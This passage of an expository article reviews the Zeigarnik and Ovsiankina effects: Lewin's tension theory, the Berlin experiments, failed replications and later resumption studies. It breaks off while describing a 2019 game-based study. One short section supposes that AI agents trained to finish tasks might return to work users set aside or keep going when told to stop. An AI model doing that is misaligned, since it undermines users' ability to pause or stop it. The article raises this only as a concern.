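# Do Interrupted Tasks Get Resumed? The Zeigarnik and Ovsiankina Effects in People and AI Agents

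## What are the Zeigarnik and Ovsiankina effects?

The Zeigarnik effect is the claim that people recall interrupted tasks better than completed ones. The Ovsiankina effect is the tendency to return to an interrupted task, without being asked, when the chance arises. Both are named after psychologists who studied under Kurt Lewin in Berlin in the 1920s. Bluma Zeigarnik (1927) reported experiments from 1924 to 1926 in *Das Behalten erledigter und unerledigter Handlungen* ("The retention of completed and uncompleted actions"). Maria Ovsiankina (1928) published her study as *Die Wiederaufnahme unterbrochener Handlungen* ("The resumption of interrupted actions"). The two studies had run in parallel, according to Lindorfer in *Ovsiankinas Pionierstudie zur Wiederaufnahme unterbrochener Handlungen*.

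The Zeigarnik effect is the claim that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones, and the Ovsiankina effect is the claim that people tend to resume interrupted tasks. Neither implies the other. Someone who has left a letter half written may mention it when asked about the morning's work but never return to it, while someone else may finish the letter without having thought about it in between. *Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) pooled the published experiments and found no general memory advantage for interrupted tasks, but a general tendency to resume them.

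### Lewin's tension theory

Why would anyone have expected the two effects to go together? Because Lewin derived both from a single account of what an intention is.

The account grew out of Lewin's disagreement with Narziss Ach, a German psychologist who tried to measure the strength of the will in reaction-time experiments. For Ach, an intention links the idea of a goal to the idea of a stimulus, and when the stimulus appears, the link steers the person towards the goal. Lewin began his career in this tradition and spent three years on such experiments, using hundreds of series of nonsense syllables. He became convinced that a learned link doesn't by itself motivate anyone to act. A habit of pulling a lever up rather than down, for example, determines only how a person pulls it. The reason to pull it at all comes from a need, such as hunger, or from something that works like a need.

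Lewin called the second possibility a quasi-need, a temporary need that an intention creates and that lasts until the person fulfills the intention. Unlike Ach's link, a quasi-need pushes the person to act even if the occasion they had in mind never comes.

Lewin stated the theory as a few numbered assumptions in a 1940 essay, reprinted in his *Field Theory in Social Science* (1951). Here G is a goal, S is the part of the person's mental life (Lewin's "system") that belongs to that goal, and t(S) is the tension in S.

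1. When a person forms the intention to reach G, tension arises in the corresponding system: t(S) > 0. In a laboratory, accepting the experimenter's instruction is enough to form the intention.
2. When the person reaches G, the tension discharges: t(S) = 0.
3. As long as t(S) > 0, a force pushes the person towards G.
4. This force acts in thought as well as in deed, so that the person tends not only to move towards the goal but also to think about the activity that leads there.

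When an experimenter interrupts a task, the tension created by the person's intention remains because the person hasn't reached the goal. By the third assumption, a force towards the goal persists, so the person should return to the task once free to act (the Ovsiankina effect). By the fourth assumption, the same force should bring the unfinished task to mind. Finished tasks have no remaining tension, so when people are asked which tasks they worked on, they should recall the unfinished ones more readily (the Zeigarnik effect).

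The prediction that people will resume interrupted tasks depends only on the first three assumptions. The prediction that they will remember those tasks better also depends on the fourth, which Lewin described as more specific than the others. If people resumed interrupted tasks without recalling them any better, a defender of the theory could give up the fourth assumption and keep the rest.

Recall is also the less clear of the two measures. Lewin saw that a request to list the tasks is itself a task, which creates its own quasi-need, and that naming a completed task satisfies this need as well as naming an interrupted one. The wish to comply with the request therefore favours both kinds of task, while the leftover tension favours only the interrupted ones. As people try harder to remember everything, the relative advantage of interrupted tasks shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that the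 two forces add up and that the leftover tension has a strength of 1. If the wish to comply also has a strength of 1, the interrupted tasks are favoured by 2 to 1, but if it has a strength of 4, they are favoured by only 5 to 4. Annie van Bergen (1968), in *Task interruption*, a Dutch dissertation that reviewed the Berlin work in detail, accordingly called recall an indirect measure of undischarged tension and resumption a direct one.

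In Lewin's theory, a goal counts as reached when the person feels they have reached it. A task that the experimenter cut short may feel finished to the person doing it, in which case no tension should remain, while a task that looks finished may still leave tension if it doesn't feel finished. Lewin also thought that tension tends to even out between neighbouring systems, slowly in a rested person and faster in a tired one, so the difference between finished and unfinished tasks should shrink with time.

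Lewin's theory is bold because it requires that people often resume interrupted tasks. On Ovsiankina's reading of Ach, nobody should, since the stimulus that started the task does not recur. Few rival theories in the psychology of the will make such clearly opposed predictions. But van Bergen complained, with some justice, that Lewin never properly defined the quasi-need or explained where its energy came from. Nobody can observe the tension directly, either. Experimenters infer it from recall and resumption, which it is meant to explain, and other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour. Lewin's answer was to draw as many different predictions from the theory as possible and test them all, even crudely, rather than measure any one of them very precisely. That is reasonable as long as the predictions hold up when other people test them.

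### The waiter in Berlin

Accounts of the Zeigarnik effect often begin with a restaurant waiter whose memory is supposed to have given Lewin the idea. The story has two versions, and *Zeigarnik and von Restorff* (MacLeod, 2020) presents both.

The better-known version comes from a 1957 book by Edwin Boring, a historian of psychology. Lewin and some friends had been talking for a long time after ordering. Lewin called the waiter over and asked what he owed. The waiter told him at once, and Lewin paid. After the friends had talked some more, Lewin called the waiter back and asked how much he had paid, but the waiter no longer knew.

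Donald MacKinnon, an American psychologist who was at the table, remembered it differently. In his version, quoted in Alfred Marrow's 1969 biography of Lewin, someone asked for the bill and the waiter knew exactly what each person had ordered without having written anything down. About half an hour later, Lewin asked him to write the bill out again. The waiter replied indignantly that they had paid and he no longer knew what they had ordered.

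The waiter forgets a sum of money in Boring's version and a list of dishes in MacKinnon's. MacLeod remarks that this discrepancy fits Frederic Bartlett's view, from the same period, that people reconstruct their memories rather than replay them. In both versions, the waiter could give some detail of the order before payment but not afterwards.

The story is therefore a handy illustration of the theory, but little more. In MacKinnon's telling, half an hour passed before the second question, and the waiter may have served other tables in that time, so he might have forgotten even if the bill had still been unpaid. To separate the effect of payment from the effect of time, Lewin would have needed a second table that had waited just as long and not yet paid. The waiter was indignant, and may also have been refusing to do a pointless job rather than forgetting. Nobody interrupted him, either;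 the story compares his task before and after it was completed. Neither version of the story shows the Ovsiankina effect, since the waiter did not go back to anything.

It is also doubtful that the evening started the research. An online biography, *Donald MacKinnon*, places his Berlin fellowship between 1927 and 1933. If that is right, and if the dinner took place during the fellowship, Zeigarnik's experiments were already over. Lewin's own history of the theory, in *Field Theory in Social Science*, starts with the experiments on association, not with a restaurant. In *Bluma Zeigarnik*, her grandson Andrey Zeigarnik (2007) likewise describes her project as one of a series that Lewin intended to confirm his field theory, and he warns in general terms that misinterpretation and rumour embellish eyewitness reports. Lewin may well have teased a waiter, perhaps more than once, but the evidence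 for either effect has to come from experiments.

### The interrupted task paradigm

Experiments on these effects use a design that psychologists call the interrupted task paradigm. People do a series of short tasks, and the experimenter lets them finish some and interrupts the others. The experimenter then measures either how well people recall the tasks or whether they resume them.

In Zeigarnik's main experiment, a participant works alone with her on 22 tasks, most taking three to five minutes, and is told to complete each as quickly and as well as he can. She lets him finish eleven and interrupts the other eleven, in an order he cannot predict. He finishes drawing his monogram, for example, but when he is absorbed in bending a folding ruler into the shape of a star, she puts the material for the next task in front of him and says, "Now do this, please." He then finishes winding a thread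 around the hooks of a wire frame, but she interrupts him when he strings beads and again when he writes out a poem he likes. After each task she puts the work in a drawer, on the pretext of keeping the table tidy, so that he won't see it and be reminded. At the end she asks him which tasks he worked on.

Zeigarnik's most important precaution was to vary which tasks she interrupted. Some tasks are more memorable than others, so if she had always interrupted the same eleven, a difference in recall might have reflected the tasks and not the interruption. She therefore divided the tasks into two groups. Half the participants completed the first group and were interrupted during the second, and the other half did the reverse.

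The score, called the recall ratio, is the number of interrupted tasks a person recalls divided by the number of completed tasks they recall. Everyone had equal numbers of both, so a ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means better recall of the interrupted tasks. One of Zeigarnik's participants recalled seven interrupted tasks and four completed ones, which gives 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75. Zeigarnik divided instead of subtracting to put people with good and bad memories on the same scale.

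To study resumption, the experimenter has to change what happens after the interruption. Ovsiankina used tasks much like Zeigarnik's. Sometimes she interrupted openly with a new task, and sometimes she staged an accident, such as dropping a box of paperclips and asking the participant to help pick them up. Afterwards she busied herself with her notes and left the participant alone for a while, without any instruction to return to the old task. She looked at whether the participant returned to it anyway. The resumption rate is the percentage of people who resume an interrupted task, or the percentage of interrupted tasks that are resumed.

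The recall ratio compares each participant's recall of interrupted tasks with their recall of completed ones, but the resumption rate has no such comparison because a finished task leaves nothing to resume. A high resumption rate therefore shows that people went back to interrupted tasks, but it does not by itself show that they did so because of an unfulfilled intention. They might have been bored, or thought the experimenter wanted the work done.

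### Why the question arises for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely, and the reward frequently depends on completing the task. But users need to be able to pause an agent, give it different work, or tell it to stop. Training that rewards finishing might make an agent return to work that its user had set aside, or keep going when told to stop, whether or not the agent has anything resembling a quasi-need.

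## Do people remember interrupted tasks better than finished ones?

Zeigarnik's participants remembered interrupted tasks much better than finished ones. Most later versions of her experiment did not reproduce the effect, including a close copy that van Bergen ran in Amsterdam in 1961. There is little evidence for other psychologists' argument that the effect appears only in certain people or settings.

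### Zeigarnik's experiments

Of the 32 adults in Zeigarnik's main experiment, 26 recalled more interrupted tasks than completed ones, three recalled equal numbers, and three recalled more completed ones. The ratio of interrupted to completed tasks recalled averaged 1.9. Of the 22 tasks, 17 were recalled more often by the people she had interrupted than by those who had finished. The difference was especially large for the poem, which was recalled by 14 of the 16 people who had to stop writing theirs out but only 4 of the 16 who finished.

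A repeat with new tasks and 15 adults (14 by van Bergen's count) gave a ratio of 2.0. Zeigarnik then tested whole groups at once, with 18 tasks each, and got ratios of 1.9 from 47 adults and 2.1 from 45 schoolchildren aged 13 and 14. All four samples gave almost the same result, which is strong early evidence for the effect.

Zeigarnik tested whether people remembered unfinished tasks better only because the small shock of being interrupted was memorable. She interrupted 12 adults on all 18 of their tasks, but let them go straight back to half of the tasks and finish them. The participants still recalled more of the unfinished tasks, and the ratio of unfinished to finished tasks recalled was 1.85.

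People might remember an interrupted task better because they expect to return to it. To test this, Zeigarnik told 12 people after each interruption that they would resume the task later, and told another 12 that they would not work on it again. Both groups remembered interrupted tasks better than finished ones, by about the same amount. She gave a further 12 people the first message about six tasks and the second about six others. They recalled both kinds better than the six tasks they completed.

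This control works only if people believed what she told them, and they may not have. In 1930, Schlote repeated the version with the promise of resumption and questioned his participants afterwards. According to van Bergen's summary, they had either paid little attention to the promise or disbelieved it.

Zeigarnik also tested tiredness and delay, which should both weaken the effect if Lewin was right. Ten people who were tired during the session recalled more completed tasks than interrupted ones. To find out whether tiredness mattered during the work or during recall, she separated the two by 13 to 15 hours. Seven people who were tired while working but rested at recall again remembered more completed tasks, while eight who were rested while working but tired at recall showed no difference. In another small study, eight people showed the usual advantage for interrupted tasks when asked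 at once, but no advantage when asked a day later. Among seventeen people who recalled their tasks both immediately and the next day, the advantage shrank by more than half.

A change of scene also seemed to affect recall. Zeigarnik had six people called away for an important phone call between the last task and the recall test, and they remembered more completed tasks. MacLeod credits her with recognizing early that forgetting depends on what happens during a delay as well as its length.

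These results fit the theory, but the groups are tiny and Zeigarnik did not always choose them beforehand. She contrasted five "infantile" adults, who typically recalled four more interrupted tasks than completed ones, with six "mature" adults, who typically recalled equal numbers. Van Bergen suspects that Zeigarnik drew both groups from her other experiments after seeing the scores. Ten schoolboys who felt trapped in the laboratory also showed no effect, which Zeigarnik explained by saying they had not become absorbed in the work. Each explanation is plausible by itself, but if tiredness, maturity, delay and lack of absorption can all be used to explain a missing effect, it is hard to say what result would have counted against her theory.

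### When she interrupted, and what she counted

Zeigarnik counted only the tasks that people named before they first hesitated, because she thought that later ones came from a deliberate search and not from leftover tension. She also noticed that people tended to name interrupted tasks first. MacLeod points out that, together, these could inflate the effect. Completed tasks that come late in the list are more likely to fall after the first pause and go uncounted, and naming some tasks can make the rest harder to remember. Zeigarnik reported, however, that counting everything people recalled made no difference, so this can hardly be the whole explanation.

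The timing of the interruption is a bigger problem. Zeigarnik stopped people when they seemed most engrossed, which she judged by eye. People recalled tasks interrupted in the middle or near the end much better than those interrupted near the beginning, so an experimenter who interrupts at set times is running a different experiment. Schlote objected that nobody can identify the moment of greatest absorption. Van Bergen also found this very difficult, and one drawing task was so short that it was extremely hard to interrupt at all.

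Zeigarnik, who knew the hypothesis, also adapted her manner to each participant so that the situation would feel the same to everyone. These adjustments gave her many chances to influence the result without meaning to. She wrote that an experienced experimenter could predict fairly accurately how acquaintances would score.

### The attempts to repeat them

Schlote was the first to repeat the main experiment, but tested only four people. Together they recalled 21 interrupted tasks and 19 completed ones. Four people are too few to settle much, although van Bergen calculated that their scores were significantly lower than those of Zeigarnik's participants.

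Schlote had more success in a different experiment. He asked people to intend to change a particular letter in a nonsense syllable, then let them make some of the changes and postponed others. Later he showed them another syllable and told them to do to it whatever came to mind first. They chose the postponed changes more often than those they had already made. Because Schlote measured what people did rather than what they could list, this result is arguably closer to the Ovsiankina effect.

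In the best-known successful replication, Alfred Marrow, later Lewin's biographer, gave 30 students in New York 20 pencil-and-paper tasks in 1938, such as adding numbers or listing books they had read. The recall ratio was 1.77, and 25 of the 30 recalled more interrupted tasks than finished ones. According to van Bergen, two East German studies, by Dancker in 1950 and Rösler in 1955, also reproduced Zeigarnik's result. Rösler's result is less clear, because Ghibellini and Meier got a ratio of 0.97 when they averaged over all 224 children in the study, some of whom had mental disabilities, and over immediate and next-day recall.

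Van Bergen failed to find the effect in two experiments, one with pairs of people and one with jigsaw puzzles. At first she assumed that the effect was real and that her designs were at fault. She had read a claim from 1959 that exact copies of Zeigarnik's experiment always gave the same result, so she copied it as closely as she could. She recruited 37 acquaintances and tested them at her home, because Zeigarnik had been on friendly terms with her participants. She left out three who recognised the experiment while they were doing it.

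Van Bergen replicated Zeigarnik's experiment carefully but could not match it exactly. She never worked out what Zeigarnik had meant by mending a chair from a matchbox, so she used mat weaving instead. None of the men could crochet, so she taught them. Half the participants knew no poem by heart, so she let them write out a nursery rhyme.

The 34 remaining people recalled 178 interrupted tasks and 202 completed ones, a ratio of 0.88. Zeigarnik instead averaged each person's ratio, which tends to give a higher figure than dividing the totals. By MacLeod's count, nine people recalled more interrupted tasks, 20 recalled more completed ones, and five recalled equal numbers. The poem was Zeigarnik's most striking case. Of the 18 people who were interrupted while working on it, 12 recalled it, compared with 14 of the 16 who finished it.

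It is safer to call this no effect than a reversal. Some people hurriedly finished a task while van Bergen was handing them the next one, and nine finished the monogram before she could stop them, so there were more completed tasks than interrupted ones to recall. If we classify each task by whether she had meant to interrupt it, the totals in her tables become 186 and 194, a ratio of 0.96. Her statistical test also showed no difference. Interrupted tasks were no more likely to come to mind first, since 17 people named an interrupted task first and the other 17 named a completed one.

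The effect found in Berlin in 1925 might have depended on using German students. To check this in Amsterdam in 1961, van Bergen repeated Marrow's experiment, which had found the effect in Americans. Her 30 Dutch students recalled fewer interrupted tasks (172 of 300) than completed ones (196 of 300).

Van Bergen then suspected that she had influenced the results herself. She hired a second experimenter, Thea Harms, who knew about Zeigarnik's study but not about the Dutch results. Harms tested 24 students and found no difference in recall between interrupted and completed tasks. Marrow's instructions had sounded rather authoritarian, so van Bergen also tested 12 students while behaving as unpleasantly as she could, snatching each interrupted task out of their hands. One student threw a ballpoint pen at her, but the group recalled both kinds of task about equally well. When she combined the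 data from all 66 students in these three experiments, they had recalled completed tasks better, and the difference was statistically significant.

Van Bergen then tried to make the effect easier to find. She reasoned that people might get used to interruptions if half their tasks ended that way, so she interrupted 15 students on only three tasks out of 20. The three should have stood out, but nobody named all of them before hesitating. The test was strict because she had picked tasks that people seldom remembered in the earlier experiments, but interrupting them didn't make people remember them more often. She next gave 40 students tasks with an obvious end, such as peeling a potato or covering a book, and again found no difference. Finally, she tested 40 schoolchildren, because Zeigarnik had reported that children were especially keen to finish, but they recalled significantly more completed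 tasks than interrupted ones.

An experimenter's expectations could in principle explain repeated failures as well as repeated successes. But Van Bergen at first expected to find the effect, and stopped expecting it only after it had failed to appear several times. Her early and late results were much the same.

Van Bergen also reviewed earlier research and concluded that fewer than half of the studies meant to show the effect did so. MacLeod counted the 44 papers that van Bergen treated as replication attempts and puts the successes at under a third. The true rate may be even lower, since van Bergen thought that journals looked down on studies without significant results, which would have made failures harder to publish. She recommended that psychologists drop the question.

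### Does it depend on the person?

Many psychologists concluded instead from the same mixed results that people differ. If some people remember interrupted tasks better and others remember completed ones better, the average difference could be close to zero even though both tendencies are real. In a 1964 review, Butterfield agreed that the Zeigarnik effect was far from consistent, but thought that which tasks a person remembered better might depend on their motivation. Van Bergen replied in 1968 that studies of personality had done little to clarify the matter.

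Atkinson's dissertation, published in 1953, was the most influential study of this kind. He sorted 83 students by their achievement motive, a lasting disposition to strive for success, and gave them tasks in a relaxed, neutral or competitive setting. He reasoned that people who want to succeed benefit from remembering an unfinished task because it is a chance to put things right, while people who mainly want to avoid feeling like failures are better off forgetting it. In the competitive setting, students with a strong motive did remember more interrupted tasks than completed ones, with a ratio of 1.24, and those with a weak motive remembered more completed ones. In the relaxed setting, however, the students with a weak motive were the ones who remembered more interrupted tasks, with a ratio of 1.27.

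Later studies give this idea little support. Ghibellini and Meier found seven studies that measured the achievement motive, and the average ratios were 1.00 for people with a strong motive, 0.92 for a moderate one and 0.96 for a weak one. But Atkinson had argued that the motive's effect depends on the setting, and only his study gave usable figures for both. An average over all settings could hide the pattern he found, so his result has not been refuted, but after more than seventy years it has not been confirmed either.

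Another proposal was that people forget interrupted tasks to protect their self-esteem, because being interrupted feels like failing when a task looks like a test of ability. Marrow had already shown that the meaning of an interruption could affect recall. He told one group that he would stop them as soon as they had shown they could do a task, so finishing it suggested they had done poorly. They recalled more finished tasks than interrupted ones. Van Bergen tried the same approach with six men, but she gave it up because three completely forgot the instruction while they worked and only one clearly followed it.

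The pooled results lean in the direction this theory predicts. Ghibellini and Meier calculated an average ratio of 0.88 when experimenters presented the tasks as a measure of ability, 0.96 in neutral settings and 1.07 in relaxed ones. But even in relaxed settings, the advantage for interrupted tasks was only 7 per cent, compared with Zeigarnik's 90. Threat might explain why people sometimes recall fewer interrupted tasks than completed ones, but it doesn't explain why they would recall many more. Van Bergen's potato experiment also tested this idea, since she told the 40 students that she was trying out the materials, not them.

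If self-protection is at work, it should be strongest in repressors, who habitually avoid threatening thoughts, and weak or absent in sensitizers, who dwell on them. Farley and Mealiea found in 1973 that both groups recalled more completed tasks than interrupted ones. According to Ghibellini and Meier, Hofstaetter's 1985 study is the only one comparing the two types that found the predicted difference.

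Green suggested in 1963 that the critical difference was between volunteers and students who had to take part for a course. Volunteers should care more about the tasks, and in his study they showed a stronger Zeigarnik effect. But the participants in van Bergen's replications of Marrow's experiment were all volunteers, as Marrow's had been, so volunteering may help but is not enough to produce the effect.

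Researchers also tested dominance, neuroticism and introversion, and found some differences in the expected direction. But if a group's average ratio is about 1, almost any way of splitting it will put one half slightly above 1 and the other slightly below. With so many traits to test, some of those splits will look impressive by chance. Only replication can show which differences are real, and most of these traits have been retested very little.

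### The time spent on each task

A more basic objection applies to nearly all these experiments. People usually spend longer on tasks they finish than on tasks the experimenter interrupts, so they have more opportunity to learn the finished ones. Butterfield considered this a crucial flaw. Even when a study finds equal recall, interrupted tasks may have a real advantage, because people remembered them just as well after spending less time on them.

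There is some evidence that people remember tasks better when they spend longer on them. Pachauri, working in London in 1935, deliberately exaggerated the differences in time between tasks and found that people tended to recall the ones they had spent longer on, whether or not they had finished them (a correlation of 0.67). Under these conditions interrupted tasks had only a slight advantage. He then gave 36 students and teachers a set of naming tasks that all lasted 40 seconds. He ended half of the tasks by saying "that will do", and in the other half he asked for ten more names before calling time. This produced a result like Zeigarnik's, and so did similar experiments with 267 schoolchildren. *Memory for Incomplete Tasks*, which re-examined the effect with word problems, also suggests that time matters, because the experimenters interrupted people after only a short time and the participants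 remembered the completed problems better.

Other results don't fit. The children in a 1934 study by Rosenzweig and Mason tended to recall the jigsaw puzzles they had spent less time on. In van Bergen's first copy of Marrow's experiment, students had spent longer on the completed tasks they recalled than on those they forgot. This was not so in the other two copies, which also found no advantage for interrupted tasks.

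Time spent on the tasks also can't explain why the Berlin and Amsterdam results differed. Zeigarnik's participants presumably spent less time on their interrupted tasks too, yet they remembered almost twice as many of those as of the finished ones. The objection is still a good reason to doubt that equal recall proves interruption doesn't affect memory. Pachauri's equal-time design deserves more attention than it has had, but a single set of experiments from 1935 cannot outweigh the later failures to replicate.

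### Was Berlin in the 1920s different?

Ghibellini and Meier suggest that Zeigarnik may have succeeded because professors and universities had great prestige in Europe at the time, so students took her tasks seriously without any special instructions. Zeigarnik wrote that her participants worked conscientiously, out of a sense of duty to her, ambition or interest in the tasks. Ghibellini and Meier add that people today may find it harder to become absorbed because phones and e-mail constantly interrupt them.

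This is a conjecture, and they present it as an assumption. The part about authority is hard to reconcile with the experiments. Van Bergen describes Zeigarnik's relationship with her participants as easy good fellowship, not deference. Neither the schoolboys who felt trapped in the laboratory nor the students whom van Bergen bullied showed the effect. If pressure to perform produced the effect, it should be strongest in studies that present the tasks as a measure of ability, but those studies have the lowest ratio of all. Schlote also found little sign of the effect in the same country only a few years later.

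Absorption is a better candidate. Zeigarnik waited until people were absorbed before she interrupted them, while several of van Bergen's participants in 1961 began eagerly but were bored before they were halfway through. If absorption matters, people should best remember the interrupted tasks they most wanted to finish, but van Bergen's records are mixed. In her copy of Zeigarnik's experiment, people openly protested at 44 interruptions and later recalled 48 per cent of those tasks, compared with 50 per cent of interrupted tasks overall. In her first copy of Marrow's experiment, they resisted 36 interruptions and recalled 50 per cent of those tasks before hesitating, compared with 39 per cent overall.

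She also compared recall in the jigsaw experiment, in which twelve psychologists and psychology students worked through 20 puzzles and were interrupted on half of them. At first they enjoyed the puzzles and disliked being interrupted, but later they were so tired of the puzzles that they welcomed the interruptions. Even among the first ten puzzles, which they had still wanted to finish, they recalled no more of the interrupted ones than of the completed ones.

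## Do people go back to interrupted tasks without being asked?

People usually go back to interrupted tasks. In Ovsiankina's main experiment, 28 people resumed and finished their task after 115 of 141 interruptions (82 per cent). In most later experiments a majority also resumed, but the rates range from about a third to 100 per cent, and the experimenters did not all measure the same behaviour. Some left people with nothing to do and watched what happened, while others let them choose between the old task and another one. In the largest study, a computer made people wait, and they could cut the wait short.

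### Ovsiankina's experiments

Between 1924 and 1926 Ovsiankina tested 124 people. Most were students, and 16 were children. They took apart puzzle rings, copied a mosaic, modelled animals in plasticine, wound up tangled yarn, sorted coloured chips into a box or shaded the squares of a chessboard pattern. She interrupted three or four tasks in a session and let people finish others so that they wouldn't guess what she was studying.

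In 94 of the 141 cases she handed people a second task and insisted that they start it, without mentioning the first. In the other 47 she made the interruption look accidental. She spilled paperclips, or seated someone in front of a drawer that she then needed to open, and stayed in their chair chatting. Or she pressed a hidden bell, and a colleague came in to ask them both for help next door, sometimes for half an hour. She also tried switching off the lights, but people stayed in their seats, often still holding their work, so carrying on afterwards would have meant little.

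Many people objected to stopping. One held on to the experimenter's hand to prevent the next interruption. Another, given a pattern to shade, first put a quick squiggle in every square and then told her she could now interrupt as often as she liked.

The free time afterwards, while she busied herself with her notes, usually lasted only 15 to 20 seconds, but that was normally long enough for people to go back to the interrupted task. She timed 50 resumptions with a stopwatch, and 86 per cent began within 20 seconds. One person compared going back to the task to scratching an itch.

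She filmed one participant in a garden with a camera hidden in a cellar, and ran a motor to cover its noise. While the participant was struggling with the puzzle rings, she pushed a pattern across the table and told the participant to shade it. Afterwards they sat idle while she wrote. They later explained that they had been waiting for her to finish to ask for the solution. When she asked them to describe their work on the rings, they picked the rings up and toyed with them, partly under the table. After another task and another interruption, she walked away, and they immediately went back to the rings in earnest.

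Ovsiankina counted a task as resumed only if the person took it up after the interruption had ended and finished it. If someone's behaviour or later account showed that they wanted to return but held back, she recorded only a tendency to resume. She treated playing with the material without finishing as a doubtful case and counted it as half a resumption in her percentages. She put people who refused to stop in a separate category and left them out of the percentages because they had never been interrupted.

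On this scoring, people resumed every task after a staged accident and 79 per cent of tasks after an open interruption. Counting tendencies to resume raises the second figure to 82 per cent. Many of the failures to resume involved three of the 28 people or one task, the tangled yarn. Without them, the rate after open interruptions was 88 per cent.

Ghibellini and Meier list the experiment's resumption rate as 91 per cent. They count tendencies to resume as resumptions, and probably took the simple average of the rates for accidental interruptions (100 per cent) and open ones (82 per cent). There were twice as many open interruptions as accidental ones, so the weighted average is 88 per cent.

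The 79 per cent resumption rate after an open interruption is better evidence for the effect than the 100 per cent rate after people helped to pick up paperclips. Those who helped could reasonably assume that the original instruction still stood, so continuing was what the experimenter had asked for. After an open interruption, it is much less clear that the instruction still stands. Many people said they had the impression that the experimenter was finished with the first task, and they went back to it anyway.

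### Boredom, interest and obedience

Ovsiankina ran several further experiments to find out why people resumed.

Boredom is unlikely to explain why people returned to a task within seconds. To see what bored people would do, she left participants alone for 10 to 15 minutes with both finished and unfinished work on the table. Participants who had their first chance to resume an interrupted task usually did so at once. Those who had only finished tasks, or tasks they had already passed up a chance to resume, often got bored. They tidied the table or remodelled a plasticine figure, but almost never settled down to complete anything.

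Enjoyment alone doesn't seem to explain why people resumed the tasks. If it did, they should also have repeated some of the tasks they had finished, which stayed on the table too. Ovsiankina saw only six real repetitions in well over 1,000 finished tasks, excluding the puzzle rings. People repeated the rings fairly often, apparently because they had solved them by luck and wanted to know how. She also demonstrated the rings or the mosaic to people without assigning them. They showed lively interest, but started on the task later in only 2 of 19 cases. When she interrupted people on these same tasks, they resumed 82 per cent of the time.

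Work that somebody else left unfinished is a better comparison than finished tasks. Ovsiankina put a partly shaded pattern and a half-assembled postcard on the table, and people completed them in 3 of 11 cases. Two of those three cases involved visitors who had wandered in out of curiosity. In a second version, participants had done the same kind of work themselves, and they showed an inclination to finish it in only 1 of 11 cases. These samples are small, and people may feel that they shouldn't touch a stranger's work. Still, people resumed their own interrupted tasks much more often, which suggests that they want to finish work mainly when they began it themselves.

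People also didn't need to see the unfinished work to try to resume it. Sometimes she hid it, and people looked for it or asked for it. One ten-year-old, after ten minutes on another task, wanted to know where the drawing had gone. Among the cases she could classify, there were 77 in which people set out to resume before seeing the work and 50 in which they did so only after seeing it.

Obedience is harder to rule out, because participants in a laboratory expect to do what the experimenter wants. Ovsiankina first weakened the instruction. She told six people to begin a task but said she didn't yet know whether they would be able to finish it. All six resumed it after she interrupted them.

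She then told people in a firm voice to give the task up. In 37 of 41 cases they tried to finish quickly or to change her mind. Afterwards they still resumed the task 64 per cent of the time, or 89 per cent counting cases where they only showed a tendency to resume. Some worked silently while she wrote and pulled their hands away when she looked up, which she called "thievish" resumption.

Lindorfer concludes that these results rule out the wish to please the experimenter as an explanation. They do show that it can't be the whole explanation, because people who sneak back to a forbidden task are not trying to please anyone. But the ban reduced actual resumption from 79 to 64 per cent. The rate stays high only if we add people who said they had wanted to resume, and they said so to an experimenter whose theory predicted it.

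Small cues from Ovsiankina may also have led participants to resume. Once, when a participant had not resumed, she began to introduce the next task by saying "So now", and the participant immediately went back to the old one. Ovsiankina thought this showed that the participant had already been close to resuming. It also shows how little encouragement a participant needed, and she was in the room for most of the trials. A stronger version of her experiment would have used an observer who didn't know which tasks were unfinished.

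### Later experiments

Other psychologists soon repeated the basic test. Ghibellini and Meier calculated resumption rates for studies by Mahler, Katz, Nowlis, Henle and Aull, Rösler, and Weiner, averaging over the conditions in each.

| Study | Participants | Tasks | Resumption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahler 1933 | 155 children and adults | 1 to 12, varied | 78% |
| Katz 1938 | 177 preschool children | 6, varied | 89% |
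| Nowlis 1941 | 180 students | 1 puzzle | 71% |
| Henle and Aull 1953 | 20 students | 1 puzzle | 100% |
| Rösler 1955 | 224 children | 16 to 22, varied | 36% |
| Weiner 1965 | 25 students | 10 tracing tasks | 48% |

Mahler offered people interesting alternatives, and they still reliably went back to the interrupted task. This is a harder test than leaving them idle, because people with nothing else to do may resume a task merely to avoid boredom, while those who have an attractive alternative need a reason to prefer the old task. The two procedures also need different baselines. Someone who picks at random between the old task and one alternative will resume half the time, but there is no equivalent chance rate for someone left with nothing else to do.

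The length of the idle period matters for the same reason. In a 1969 experiment by Malerstein, the experimenter left the room after the interruption, and people had 20 idle minutes. The average resumption rate was 57 per cent in a group that included hospital patients. Ghibellini and Meier point out that some of the patients may have resumed only to pass the time. That is much less likely when the idle period lasts 20 seconds, as it did in most of Ovsiankina's trials.

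Katz's high rate shows that the tendency is already common in young children. It is weak evidence on whether people resume tasks out of obedience, though, because children are used to finishing what adults set them. All 20 students in Henle and Aull's study resumed the puzzle, but that would happen in about one in twenty samples of that size even if only 86 per cent of all students would resume it. Nowlis's rate of 71 per cent is a safer guide to what students do with a single puzzle, because she had nine times as many participants.

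The low rates are harder to explain. Some of Rösler's children had mental disabilities, but that may not explain why they resumed so little, since Rethlingshafer found an average rate of 73 per cent in 1941 among 99 people, some of whom also had mental disabilities. Rösler also gave the children far more tasks than most experimenters did, and they may have lost interest in going back to any one of them. Weiner's students did the dull work of tracing geometrical forms, but several of Ovsiankina's participants resumed even tasks they said they disliked. Weiner's rate of 48 per cent is also imprecise, because it comes from only 25 students. Neither result undermines the finding that people often resume, but together they make it unsafe to assume that most people will do so in any given setting.

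### Cutting short a wait

The largest study, *Just a click away* (Birk, Mandryk and Baumann, 2019), used a quite different test. It recruited 875 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They played a version of Bejeweled, a game where players swap coloured gems to line up three or more of the same colour. To make the game seem networked, the program simulated connecting to other players before each round and showed an invented ranking afterwards.

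In the first of the study's three experiments, 208 people played four one-minute rounds of a game. Twice, the game stopped and they saw a message that the network connection was lost and that they should wait 60 seconds, with a countdown timer and, below it, a button to continue at once. One message appeared in the middle of a round and the other after a round had ended. The second experiment, with 457 people, was the same except that the countdown lasted 10 seconds. In the third, 210 people played twelve rounds and saw the 10-second message five times during a round and once after one. Ghibellini and Meier describe the wait as 60 seconds, but that applies only to the first experiment.

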